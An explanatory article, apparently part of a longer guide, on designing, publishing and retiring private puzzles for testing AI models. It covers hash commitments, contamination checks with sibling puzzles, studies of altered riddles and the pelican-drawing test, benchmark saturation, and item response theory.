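A held-out set is a group of questions that the tester keeps private while publishing or using the rest. If a model does much better on the exposed questions than on equally hard held-out ones, it may have learned the exposed ones. Someone with a single puzzle can make the same comparison by writing a similar puzzle at the start and not sending it to any model until they suspect a leak. Truong and colleagues stress that hiding questions once is not enough, and they recommend rotating them, writing new ones and limiting how often any model sees them.

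A hash lets a tester prove later that a puzzle existed on a certain date, without revealing it now. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, a changed comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the text. The procedure is:

1. Put the puzzle, its control version, the answers and the scoring rule in one file.
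2. Add a line of random characters. Without it, someone who had a good guess at a short puzzle could hash the guess and see whether it matched.
3. Calculate the file's hash and post it somewhere that shows a date the tester can't alter.
4. Keep the file unchanged. When the puzzle is no longer in use, publish it so that others can calculate the hash and compare.

A matching hash shows that the tester did not rewrite the question or the answer key after seeing how the models did. It can't show that the tester invented the puzzle, kept it from leaking or reported the results honestly. A tester could also post hashes for 20 puzzles and later reveal only the three that made a favourite model look good, so testers should say how many puzzles they hashed.

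### What secrecy costs

When a puzzle is secret, nobody else can check whether the answer is right, and even careful reviewers can miss a lot. Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI published it. OpenAI later had at least six engineers audit each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Some tests rejected any solution that did not use a particular function name, which the description never mentioned. The audit covered the problems most likely to be faulty, but the faults it found still affect about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A private puzzle that two friends have looked at is unlikely to be more reliable, except that a question about a key has less in it to go wrong.

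Openness also helps people find faults in how a test is run. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is the open counterpart of the mystery game, with a public prompt and puzzle generator. In October 2026 an outside organisation, Generality Labs, audited it and approved it overall, but found that several Claude configurations often used up their token budgets without submitting a move, and that those budgets varied within a single version of the benchmark. Epoch AI fixed the main problems, retested every model it could and published the code. It also admitted that, because of poor records, it couldn't confirm which version of Stockfish, the chess program that supplied the right answers, it had used. Epoch AI calls the mystery game "highly analogous", but outsiders can't check whether that game has had similar problems.

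Secrecy also hides how the tester chose the puzzle. Suppose a tester has five private puzzles, each equally likely to favour either of two equally good models. The chance that at least one puzzle favours the tester's preferred model is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. Reporting only that puzzle would be misleading even if every run was genuine. Companies can select results too. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers, and published only the strongest. They also worry that the private tests Scale AI uses to rank models may resemble the training data it has sold to developers.

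People who want benchmarks fully open argue that any hidden part gives insiders an advantage, and that testers should deal with contamination by continually adding questions. Others would accept complete secrecy, because a reproducible result is useless if the models have memorised the answers. Truong and colleagues propose a compromise in which testers keep a test's content private but publish its design. The content is the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules. The design is the ability the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They follow the example of the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

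This separation is useful, but the five case studies don't test whether it makes a benchmark last longer or earn more trust, and the two parts are hard to separate in a small test. Describing the key puzzle as "an errand where the model must notice that an object is somewhere else" would reveal its design, and anyone could use that description to write many similar puzzles. Epoch AI evidently saw this risk, since it hides the game as well as the positions. For a single puzzle, the public description has to be vaguer, such as "an everyday planning question with an unstated condition". The tester can still provide some evidence of what the puzzle measures by publishing the scores on the puzzle and its control version without the wording of either.

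### What to disclose, and when

None of this matters much to someone who is choosing a chatbot for personal use and has nobody else to convince. A tester who wants to publish results can release information in stages:

| Stage | Publish | Keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | The hash and the number of puzzles | The whole file |
| While the puzzle is in use | The general skill, models, dates, settings, number of runs, and pass rates on both versions | The wording, catch, answers, scoring rule and replies |
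| When it is no longer in use | The file and every reply, including failed and unfinished runs | The unused sibling puzzle |

During the second stage, it helps to have one other person run the puzzle independently and confirm the marking. The tester should also keep a private list of every company that has received the puzzle, noting the date and whether it was sent through an app or direct access. If a later model suddenly passes, the tester can then check whether its developer could have had a copy before the training cutoff.

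The stages should change if the result is likely to affect other people's decisions. A remark that a new model failed "my secret test" does little harm, but someone who tells an employer or the public that a model is unfit for a job should publish the puzzle and the model's replies with the claim, because replacing a puzzle is easier than undoing a decision based on a wrong answer key.

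## Checking whether a model has learned the puzzle itself

A list of every company that has received a puzzle can show only that a developer might have had a copy, not that the model learned from it. Sibling puzzles give a more direct test. A model that has become better at spotting unstated conditions should improve about as much on the siblings as on the original, while one that has only learned the original should improve mostly on that puzzle.

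A sibling of the key puzzle could be: "I want my only winter coat shortened. The tailor downstairs closes in an hour. My brother has the coat until tonight. Should I go now or tomorrow?" In a made-up example, a tester writes four siblings like this and runs all five puzzles 20 times each on an older model and a newer one:

| | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6/20 (30%) | 19/20 (95%) | 65 points |
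| Four siblings | 24/80 (30%) | 44/80 (55%) | 25 points |

The newer model improved by 25 points on the siblings, so it has probably gained some real ability. It improved by 65 points on the original, and the extra 40 points look specific to that puzzle. The size of this difference is very uncertain, because chance variation between runs gives it a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 67 points.

The tester should also look at each sibling separately. If the newer model passed 11 of the 20 runs on every sibling, the original stands out. If it passed 20, 19, 4 and 1, the original looks like one of three puzzles that the model can now solve, and there is little reason to suspect a leak. With only four siblings, the original would show the largest gain one time in five even if nothing had leaked and all five puzzles were similar. Reducing that to one in 20 would take 19 siblings.

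The tester should run the older and newer models on the sibling puzzles on the same day, but if the tester saves the siblings until they suspect a leak, the older model may no longer be available. When Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1 in July 2026, DeepSeek was about to retire the model name they used, after which the same request might go to a different model. Testers can avoid this problem by saving an open-weight model on their own computer.

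### Why siblings are rarely equal

Apart from the model having learned the puzzle, the most likely explanation for a gap is that the siblings are harder than the original. In the made-up example, the older model scored 30% on both, which suggests they were equally hard for that model, but not necessarily for others. Real models can do much worse on one sibling than another for no obvious reason. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B chose to drive in none of the six wordings of the car wash question, but in two of six when the errand was filling the tank and four of six when it was replacing a flat tyre.

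The "Alice in Wonderland" questions, which became well known in 2024, show how large these differences can be. Each question says that Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and asks how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) ran four versions with different small numbers 60 times each on GPT-4. GPT-4 got one version right almost every time and another almost never. The models could handle easier questions about the same family, such as how many brothers Alice's sister has, so they had not misunderstood the family or the numbers.

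GPT-4's scores on its best and worst versions of the problem differed by nearly 100 points. Someone who tested only those two versions, starting with the best, might have concluded that the model had memorised the first one. The researchers instead take the swings as a sign that the models did not recognise the versions as the same problem. Later reasoning models, including o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, did better on average, but their scores still varied a lot between versions.

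Nezhurina and colleagues also looked for leaks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on versions of the problem that came out before the model did than on versions written afterwards. This may be because it had trained on the older ones, but the newer ones could also be harder. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on Alice questions, and it went from almost no right answers to strong results across the versions. So if a puzzle leaks and its other versions differ only in their numbers, training on the leaked one could raise the scores on all of them, and comparing those scores would not reveal the leak.

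Changing more of the puzzle makes this less likely but can make the siblings harder. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem using 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition in which school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. The researchers swapped the letters of each language under rules that kept the solution the same. In Turkish, for instance, the vowel in a suffix depends on the vowel before it, so a swap that broke up the pairs of vowels that go together would have spoiled the puzzle.

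The best models' scores fell from about 0.59 on the originals to 0.48 on the disguised versions. Two further checks show that memorised answers can't explain the whole drop. In a trial with 172 people, those who got disguised puzzles did 5.7% worse, probably because the words looked stranger. The models' scores also dropped when the researchers disguised puzzles from the 2025 competition before anyone had published them. No model could have memorised those answers, but a model that has learned some Welsh has an advantage on an undisguised puzzle about Welsh. Similarly, a model may have learned more about car washes than about tailors.

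Khouja and colleagues also removed the information needed to solve the puzzles. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, compared with 2% of the disguised ones. A tester can do the same with the key puzzle by deleting the sentence about the sister. If the model still answers that the sister has the key, it was trained on the puzzle.

### The pelican on a bicycle

Simon Willison asks models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, a format that describes a picture in code. His request is public and famous, so AI companies have the opportunity and a reason to train for it. In November 2025, Willison responded to people who suspected companies of doing so, arguing in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025) that they would get caught. If a model suddenly drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it to draw other creatures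 on other vehicles. If those drawings were much worse, it would be obvious that the model had been trained for the pelican test.

Willison added that even the best models' pelicans still looked "laughably awful", so any such training was not working well. He joked that his long-term plan was to trick several companies into spending vast sums on cheating until he got one great pelican. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had also denied training for the test, writing "we do not hill climb on svg art".

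The threat of being caught depends on someone checking, and Willison had only occasionally tried a few other animals and vehicles. In July 2026, Castillo (2026) tested such combinations systematically in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*. He made 48 prompts by combining eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Seven models from different companies drew each prompt three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the action in each drawing from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

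Pelicans ranked sixth among the eight animals, and bicycles ranked fifth among the six vehicles. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd among the 48 combinations. This is the opposite of what heavy training on that drawing should produce, but a pelican may be harder to draw than a cat, and a bicycle is harder to draw than a skateboard.

Castillo therefore used a regression to adjust for difficulty. It estimates how good each company's drawings are overall and how hard each of the 48 combinations is, and Castillo then compared the actual scores with what those estimates predict. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company's pelicans score 0.1 points higher than predicted and its bicycles 0.2 points higher. Its pelican on a bicycle should then score about 0.3 points higher, and only a larger increase would suggest training on the exact prompt.

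No company had a statistically significant boost on the combination or on pelicans. The largest boost on the combination was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2 (p = 0.12). Gemini 3.5 Flash had a significant boost of 0.27 points on bicycles (p = 0.022), but Castillo ran 21 tests, and about one would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance.

Some people had also suspected memorisation because the drawings look so alike. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, which happened with no other combination. But 81% of drawings with bicycles faced right, as did 78% of those with pelicans. If each drawing of a combination had a 90% chance of facing right, all 21 would face right about one time in nine. With 48 combinations, Castillo was not surprised that this happened for one of them.

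The study is good evidence against crude training on Willison's prompt, but it could easily miss something subtler. Its confidence intervals averaged about ±0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5, so a real boost of 0.6 points would reach significance only about half the time. All the ratings came from one model, and Castillo did not check whether it would give the same drawing the same rating twice. He spent about $80 on the experiment, which limited him to three drawings per prompt.

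The regression also compares each company with the average of the seven. If all of them had trained on pelicans riding bicycles to the same extent, the combination would look easy and no company would show a boost. The low ranking is the only evidence against this. Running the same 48 prompts on models from before the test became famous would show whether results for the pelican on a bicycle had improved faster than the rest.

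One of the siblings was also faulty, because "plane" is ambiguous. Models often took it to mean a flat surface and drew the animal standing on it. The software that identified objects found no vehicle in 25 of the 168 plane drawings. Planes came last among the vehicles, just below bicycles, but bicycles might well have been last if Castillo had written "airplane".

Comparisons like this cannot detect training on SVG drawings in general, because such training would improve the otter on a scooter as much as the pelican. Castillo says Google does this openly, and he finds it the more plausible explanation for other companies too. Whether it counts as cheating depends on the tester's purpose. The training helps someone who needs SVG drawings, but it may mislead someone who uses the pelican as a sign of broader ability.

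Willison (2026) called the study "excellent" and said that his own spot checks had never been nearly as diligent. Willison's argument became stronger when Castillo published his code, because anyone can now repeat the check on a new model. The argument is much weaker for a private puzzle, because only the puzzle's owner can notice anything odd.

### When familiarity makes a model fail

A model that has learned a puzzle too well can also get a changed version wrong, as many did with Kagi's altered riddle about the surgeon. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested this in June 2026 with 30 riddles from the internet. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The traditional answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, the next day, so there is nothing to explain.

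The researchers ran all 60 texts ten times on nine models. On average, the models answered 84.9% of the famous riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The marking was generous, and even accepted that the horse was called Sunday and left on a Monday. To check that the altered riddles weren't simply harder, the researchers also gave six items each to 100 adults, who did much better on the altered versions:

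| | Famous riddles | Altered riddles | Famous riddles recited almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

For the last column, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a famous riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and to fail the altered version. For a model that would otherwise pass half the time, an increase in recall of one standard deviation corresponded to a pass rate of about 59% on the famous riddle and 43% on the altered one.

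But memory alone did not explain the results. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recited the same number of riddles, yet one failed most of the altered versions while the other passed 86%. The nine models might have noticed more of the changes with extended reasoning, which none of them used.

Other studies have found the same weakness. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered ones, often repeating a remembered solution that no longer fitted. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) used a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the classic version, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant can switch to the remaining one. Switching is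 the right choice there, but several models also recommended it in the variant, where it is wrong.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), researchers made 97 well-known puzzles trivially easy, and all the models did much worse on these than on the originals. The researchers then had a third version written, which kept the logic of the easy puzzles but changed the setting. A model that fails the easy puzzle in its familiar wording but solves it in the new setting can do the reasoning, so the familiar wording must have misled it.

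Asking how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry" is now useful mainly as an example of this problem. In 2024, chatbots often answered two instead of three, partly because a model receives text as tokens and does not see separate letters. A reasoning model can get around this by spelling the word out in its chain of thought. But people have posted the question and its answer so often that a model could also have learned "three" without counting. A misspelling such as "strawberrry", which has four r's, is a better test.

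The control version does the same job for a private puzzle, but an overcautious model can fail it as easily as one that has memorised "tomorrow". An overcautious model would probably fail the siblings' controls too, so if a model fails only the original's control, memorisation is the more likely cause.

### Does passing the car wash question carry over?

Many models were still failing the car wash question itself in the spring of 2026. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks ran a version of it 51 times on chatbots in early May and marked 21 of the answers as failures. Models that do pass may have learned only this one question.

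Contamination can't explain most of the passes in Opper's test. The car wash question appeared on Mastodon on 15 February and Wunderlich published the results four days later, so the 53 models had almost certainly finished training before it spread. Only those with web search could have looked it up. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all ten runs and later solved all of Li and colleagues' puzzles about objects that had to be present. Those puzzles don't seem to have included the car wash, since its number is on the list of scenarios the researchers dropped. Kimi K2.5 passed only five of Opper's runs but solved 96% of the same puzzles, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed none but solved 69%. A model that had learned only the car wash question would do well on it and badly on similar puzzles, and none of the three models showed that pattern.

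This comparison is loose because the two tests used different settings. It also doesn't cover models trained after February, whose training data could have included the question thousands of times. Li and colleagues' results for newer models are mixed. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 96% of these puzzles right, but the ten models together failed the one about new tyres more than half the time.

Models did much worse on SaliTrap, a July 2026 benchmark by Wu and colleagues. Its requests use the same basic trap as the car wash question, in which prominent numbers distract from a condition that makes the plan impossible. Someone might ask how much petrol to buy for a battery-electric car, how many umbrellas would prevent yesterday's rain, or whether photographs of banknotes will cover a bill. The requests contain six such numbers on average, and models did worse when there were more. The best of the 12 models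 rejected only a little over half of the requests, and eight rejected fewer than 30%.

DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected only 14.4%, although it had come first in Li and colleagues' main comparison that same month. Differences between the tests could explain this. Li and colleagues offered two options, one of which was right, whereas a model facing SaliTrap has to object without being asked to. Wu and colleagues also kept only requests that at least one of four strong models had failed, and every model failed the same 207 of the 1,145. SaliTrap's requests are therefore too hard to serve as siblings of the car wash question, and low scores on them don't show that models which pass that question have merely memorised it.

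Wu and colleagues also measured how often models comply with a request after recognising the trap. They report a rate of 86.2% for GLM-5.1, but this excludes responses in which the model recognised the trap and refused straight away. Including those responses lowers the rate to about 56%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same correction lowers it from 53.1% to about 17%.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, a follow-up from August 2026, studied two open-weight models that fail questions of this kind. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity when the prompt stated the hidden condition, then copied that activity into a run where the prompt omitted it. In Qwen3-14B, this shifted the odds towards the right answer by a factor of about 600 and had little effect on the controls. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect, even though a probe could detect the condition in the model's activity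 with 88% accuracy. So a model can fail a sibling despite having the knowledge it needs. If it passes the original, the famous wording may have prompted it to use that knowledge, which would be a weaker kind of learning than memorising the answer.

### When a model names the puzzle

Sometimes a model's answer identifies the question as a known test. In Opper's later poll, the answer from Perplexity's Sonar Pro mentioned the "AI car wash test" and named Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 as models that pass it. Sonar Pro can search the web and its answer included citations, so it had probably just found the test online. In February it had scored only 4/10.

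If a model without web search mentions a name or detail that isn't in the prompt, that is strong evidence that the puzzle was in its training data. GPT-5.2 produced such evidence when it recalled a software version that the programming problem did not mention. With a private puzzle, the equivalent would be a detail that appears only in the tester's own file.

Calling a question "a riddle" or "a trick" is much weaker evidence, because a short question with an odd choice at the end looks like a riddle even to someone who has never seen it. A model that calls the question a riddle can also still answer it wrongly. chorrocks reports that in April 2026 DeepSeek R1 inferred that the car had to be at the car wash, classed the question as a riddle, and then recommended walking. In May it again called the question a "humorous or paradoxical riddle" but recommended driving.

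chorrocks attributes the change to an update by DeepSeek and leaves open whether it had anything to do with the car wash question. It may not need an explanation at all, because the comparison rests on one run at each date. A model that passes half the time would fail and then pass in one such pair out of four. chorrocks also can't tell whether the Claude models pass because they reason better or because they have met the question before.

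Rewording a famous puzzle does not always hide it. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, some of the stronger models named the original problem when given a disguised version, so their scores on the disguised versions may partly reflect memory. A tester who sees this should write another variant with a less similar story.

Marking the runs that mention a trick lets testers compare their pass rate with that of the other runs. On the control version, a model that calls the question a trick and answers "tomorrow" is reacting to the style of the question. Calling it a trick does no harm if the model still tells the user to go now.

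A model may have learned the puzzle even if its output doesn't mention recognising it, so the tester can also try Fascendini and colleagues' recitation test, which gives the model the first 40% of the text and asks it to recite the rest. They chose 40% because 20% often did not identify the riddle, and after 60% there was little left to recite except "How is that possible?" For the key puzzle, the prompt would stop at "The locksmith". Many models might guess that the shop closes soon, but one that adds a sister who has the key until tonight has almost certainly seen the puzzle. Failing to recite the puzzle is much weaker evidence that a model hasn't learned it, since Qwen3.5 397B reproduced only one of the 30 riddles almost word for word but closely paraphrased many others.

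## How a puzzle loses value without leaking, and when to retire it

Even if a puzzle stays secret, models can get better at whatever it tests until every new one solves it. Testers can easily misjudge how fast this is happening because they tend to keep puzzles that a model has just failed, and some of those failures were bad luck.

### A dungeon that lasted four months

In April 2026 Derek James built a text adventure, a game in which the player types commands and reads what happens. He describes it in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*. The game had ten rooms, and the player had to collect three keys to open the final door. The hardest part was a rotating room in the middle. The player had to find a handle, fit it to a crank two rooms away, and turn it until the rotating room's openings lined up with the neighbouring doorways. A diagram beside the crank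 changed with each turn, and earlier models often acted as if the crank only changed the diagram. James expected this puzzle to stop models "for a good long while".

He wrote his own game because he wanted a small one that he controlled and that no model had trained on. In the comments on *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, a copy of his post on the forum LessWrong, he adds that training data may not have mattered much. Models had done badly at Zork, a famous text adventure, even though the web has plenty of complete solutions.

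James connected the models to the game through a harness, a program that passes text and commands between them. He kept improving the harness, adding a map, a record of past actions, and a step that made the model state a hypothesis before each move and revise it afterwards. In June he reported in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* that none of this had really helped. Models up to Claude Opus 4.8 still failed, and some got through the rotating room by luck. In July Claude Fable 5 worked out the rotating room in two of three trials but could not finish the game.

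In August, Claude Opus 5 finished the puzzle in 76 turns. A perfect player would need 48. James had adjusted the harness the night before, and this probably helped, since Opus 5 solved the rotating room by testing one hypothesis after another, as the harness required. But a similar harness had not been enough for Opus 4.8, so the newer model must have made a large difference too. Running Fable 5 on the final version would help show how much each contributed.

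James then checked whether hints or solutions had leaked between the parts of his system, and found no leaks. This check could not cover the training data, and his newsletter had explained the crank and the rotating room in April. But Opus 5 did not play as if it had been trained on the solution. It first guessed that the crank turned the entrance hall, then that it opened a gold lock, and it noticed the open passage only after going to check the lock. On a later puzzle it formed three wrong hypotheses and nearly left behind the lantern it needed. James says he would have been suspicious if it had solved everything on the first attempt.

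### SimpleBench

SimpleBench provides a longer record. It is a set of everyday reasoning and trick questions by Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained. On an early version of its website, Philip called the questions "fully private" and said that people could score 90% or more while leading models got less than 50%. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, there are 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs. These are some of the leading scores over two years:

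| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 51.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (updated) | June 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |

The newest score comes from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's copy of the leaderboard from 8 September. It also lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, and both scores are above the human baseline of 83.7%. The introduction on the benchmark's own page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, seems to predate both scores, since it lists Claude Fable as the top model, at 81.9%, and ranks people above every model tested.

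The human baseline is too rough to show exactly when models overtook people. Nine people answered 25 questions each, for a total of 225 answers. Even if all those answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, and differences between the nine people make it wider. Neither Fable 5's deficit of 1.8 points nor Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points is therefore a clear difference from human performance. The rise in model scores from 41.7% to 86.6% is far too large to be chance. Companies received the questions each time their models took the test, so a leak could explain some of the rise, but models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all improved a great deal.

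Privacy does not seem to protect larger benchmarks from saturation either. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and judged nearly half of them saturated. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and public ones were no more likely to be saturated than private ones. But only four of the 60 were private, so the study could easily have missed a benefit from privacy.

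The "nearly half" also depends on how the researchers measured saturation. They take the gap between the best and fifth-best models, divide it by the standard error of that gap, and calculate

S = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

A score near 1 means the top models are too close to tell apart. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculate the standard error from the square root of the number of questions, so SimpleBench's 213 questions count as about 15. The five best SimpleBench scores that Tabbit lists run from 86.6% down to 81.9%. These give SimpleBench a saturation score of 0.89, which the researchers class as high. If all 213 questions counted, it would get 0.17, which they class as low. When they used full question counts on their own data, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18.3% stayed in the same class.

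### Why keeping only the failures is misleading

Choosing puzzles because models fail them, as Yang does, can make later models look better than they are. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a tester writes 40 puzzles and that a model has a true pass rate of 50% on each. The tester runs each puzzle once, discards the 20 or so that the model passes, and keeps the rest, on which the model has scored 0%. If the tester runs the same model again on those 20, it will pass about ten, and its score will rise to 50%. A new model that was no better would show the same rise, and the tester would probably mistake it for progress.

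The size of the false rise depends on how much luck there was in the first run. If p is the true pass rate on each puzzle, the expected score on the second run is

(average of p(1 − p)) / (average of (1 − p))

with both averages taken over all 40 puzzles. In the example this is 0.25/0.5, or 50%. If the model instead passes half the puzzles 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, it is 0.09/0.5, or 18%. A model that always gives the same answer to the same puzzle would score 0% again.

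Repeated runs solve this part of the problem. A model with a true pass rate of 50% on a puzzle will fail all ten of ten runs only about one time in a thousand. The tester should also set aside the runs used to choose the puzzles, run the old model again, and compare the new model's score with the old model's second score.

More runs can't help if the model used to choose the puzzles has consistent weaknesses of its own. Suppose that models X and Y each always solve 20 of the 40 puzzles and always fail the other 20, and that whether X solves a puzzle is unrelated to whether Y does. A tester who uses X every day keeps the 20 puzzles that X fails. Y will solve about ten of them and X none, however often the tester runs them, although the two models are equally good on the full 40.

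Justin Li's *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) examines the same problem in benchmarks that use a panel of models to filter questions. In his made-up example, a question stays only if fewer than two of four models pass it. When exactly one of the first three has passed, the question stays if the fourth model fails and is removed if it passes. Being on the panel can therefore never raise a model's score on the remaining questions, provided the benchmark scores the same answers it used for filtering. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the disadvantage persisted when the models answered in a different prompt format, which suggests that some of it came from lasting weaknesses.

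Two well-known tests used this kind of filtering. According to *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), the makers of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, discarded questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. They then wrote more questions without that filter, and GPT-3 models did significantly better on those. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rejected any question that a leading model could answer. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) gives early scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1, and says the low scores were intentional.

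The tester can fix this by keeping some of the puzzles that the first model passes. In the example with X and Y, the tester could keep all 20 of X's failures and a random ten of its 20 passes, and count each of those ten twice. X then scores 0 + 20 = 20 out of 40, and Y scores about 10 + 10 = 20. The comparison is fair again, with ten fewer puzzles to run.

### What another run is worth

Keeping only puzzles that a model fails every time causes a different problem, because a puzzle that every model fails can't separate them any better than one that every model passes. Item response theory, which exam designers use to judge their questions, gives a way to measure this. The simplest version, described in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), gives each model an ability θ and each puzzle a difficulty b. The pass rate is

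p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

so a model passes half the time when its ability equals the puzzle's difficulty.

The information in a run measures how much the run helps to estimate θ. When θ rises slightly, the pass rate p rises by p(1 − p) times as much. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is also p(1 − p). Information is the square of the pass rate's rate of change divided by this variance, which equals p(1 − p).

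| Pass rate | Information per run | Runs needed to match ten at 50% | Pass rate if ability rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 10 | 73% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 16 | 92% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 28 | 96% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 53 | 98% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 253 | 99.6% |

The same improvement in ability that raises one model's success rate on a puzzle from 50% to 73% raises another's from 95% to 98%, and a tester doing ten runs would almost never notice the second change. The scale is symmetric, so a run gives as little information when the success rate is 5% as when it is 95%.

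The simple formula assumes that models don't guess. A model that picks "now" or "tomorrow" at random passes the key puzzle half the time, so the formula gives its runs the highest possible value even though they contain no information about its reasoning. The control version guards against this, because a guessing model's selectivity is close to zero.

The formula also assumes that all puzzles are equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses a version that multiplies p(1 − p) by the square of a puzzle's discrimination (how sharply its pass rate rises with ability). If unclear wording halves a puzzle's discrimination, each run at the same pass rate gives a quarter as much information.

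A tester should not retire a puzzle too soon, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of its pass rate. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that many benchmark questions seemed to contain almost no information about the strongest and weakest models. This problem largely disappeared when the analysis allowed for uncertainty about how hard each question was. A model that scores 10/10 on a private puzzle could have a true pass rate as low as 72%, where each run is still worth 0.20.

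### When to retire, harden or replace a puzzle

These rules follow for a puzzle with a control version and a few siblings:

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Models' pass rates differ clearly | Keep the puzzle as it is |
| Leading models from two or more companies pass at least 19 of 20 runs on both versions | Stop using it to compare leading models, but keep it as a check on later ones |
| They pass the original but often fail the control | Keep it and compare balanced scores |
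| A model improves much more on the original than on the siblings | Suspect a leak and switch to an unused sibling |
| Every model fails every run | Check the answer key on more people, then try again with the next models |

The threshold of 19 out of 20 is a judgement. At a pass rate of 95%, the tester needs about five times as many runs as at 50% to learn the same amount, and writing a new puzzle is usually less work. Requiring models from more than one company to reach the threshold makes it less likely that one lucky set of runs, or one leak, will end a useful test.

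By these rules, James retired his dungeon just as it was becoming useful for comparing models. While every model failed, it could not distinguish between them. Once one model had finished, he could have compared later models by how often they finished and, even if they all did, by how many turns they took. But he wanted to know whether any model could do this kind of reasoning, and one convincing run answered that. He considered enlarging the dungeon or randomising its paths and decided there was no point.

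A tester who still wants to compare models can make the puzzle harder. For the key puzzle, the tester could mention the sister early in a long message about the day's errands and ask for a plan for the afternoon. This is a new puzzle, so it needs its own control and its own trial on people. The tester should also run the old and new versions on the same two or three models. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether a drop in scores means that the puzzle got harder or that the models got worse.

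Another way to make a test harder is to change the scoring rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by Google researchers, did this with 544 elementary prompts, grouped into families of four similar ones. The five best models got 96–98% right on single runs, but averaged only 85.8% when a model had to get a whole family right consistently. The stricter score matters to someone who needs a model that never makes silly mistakes. For one puzzle, though, it adds no information beyond a count of the failures. If a model passes 97% of runs, it will pass ten in a row about 74% of the time, which only appears to leave more room for improvement.

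A puzzle that leading models have solved is still an easy way to check whether a new model, or a change to an app, has made something worse. Some failures are normal. A model that passes a puzzle 95% of the time will fail at least two of ten runs about 9% of the time, so someone who runs ten old puzzles ten times each has a better than even chance of seeing this on at least one of them. Three or more failures on a given puzzle happen only about 1% of the time, so that puzzle is worth running again. If the failures continue, the tester should check the settings before blaming the model, because a change in the default reasoning effort can look like a loss of ability.

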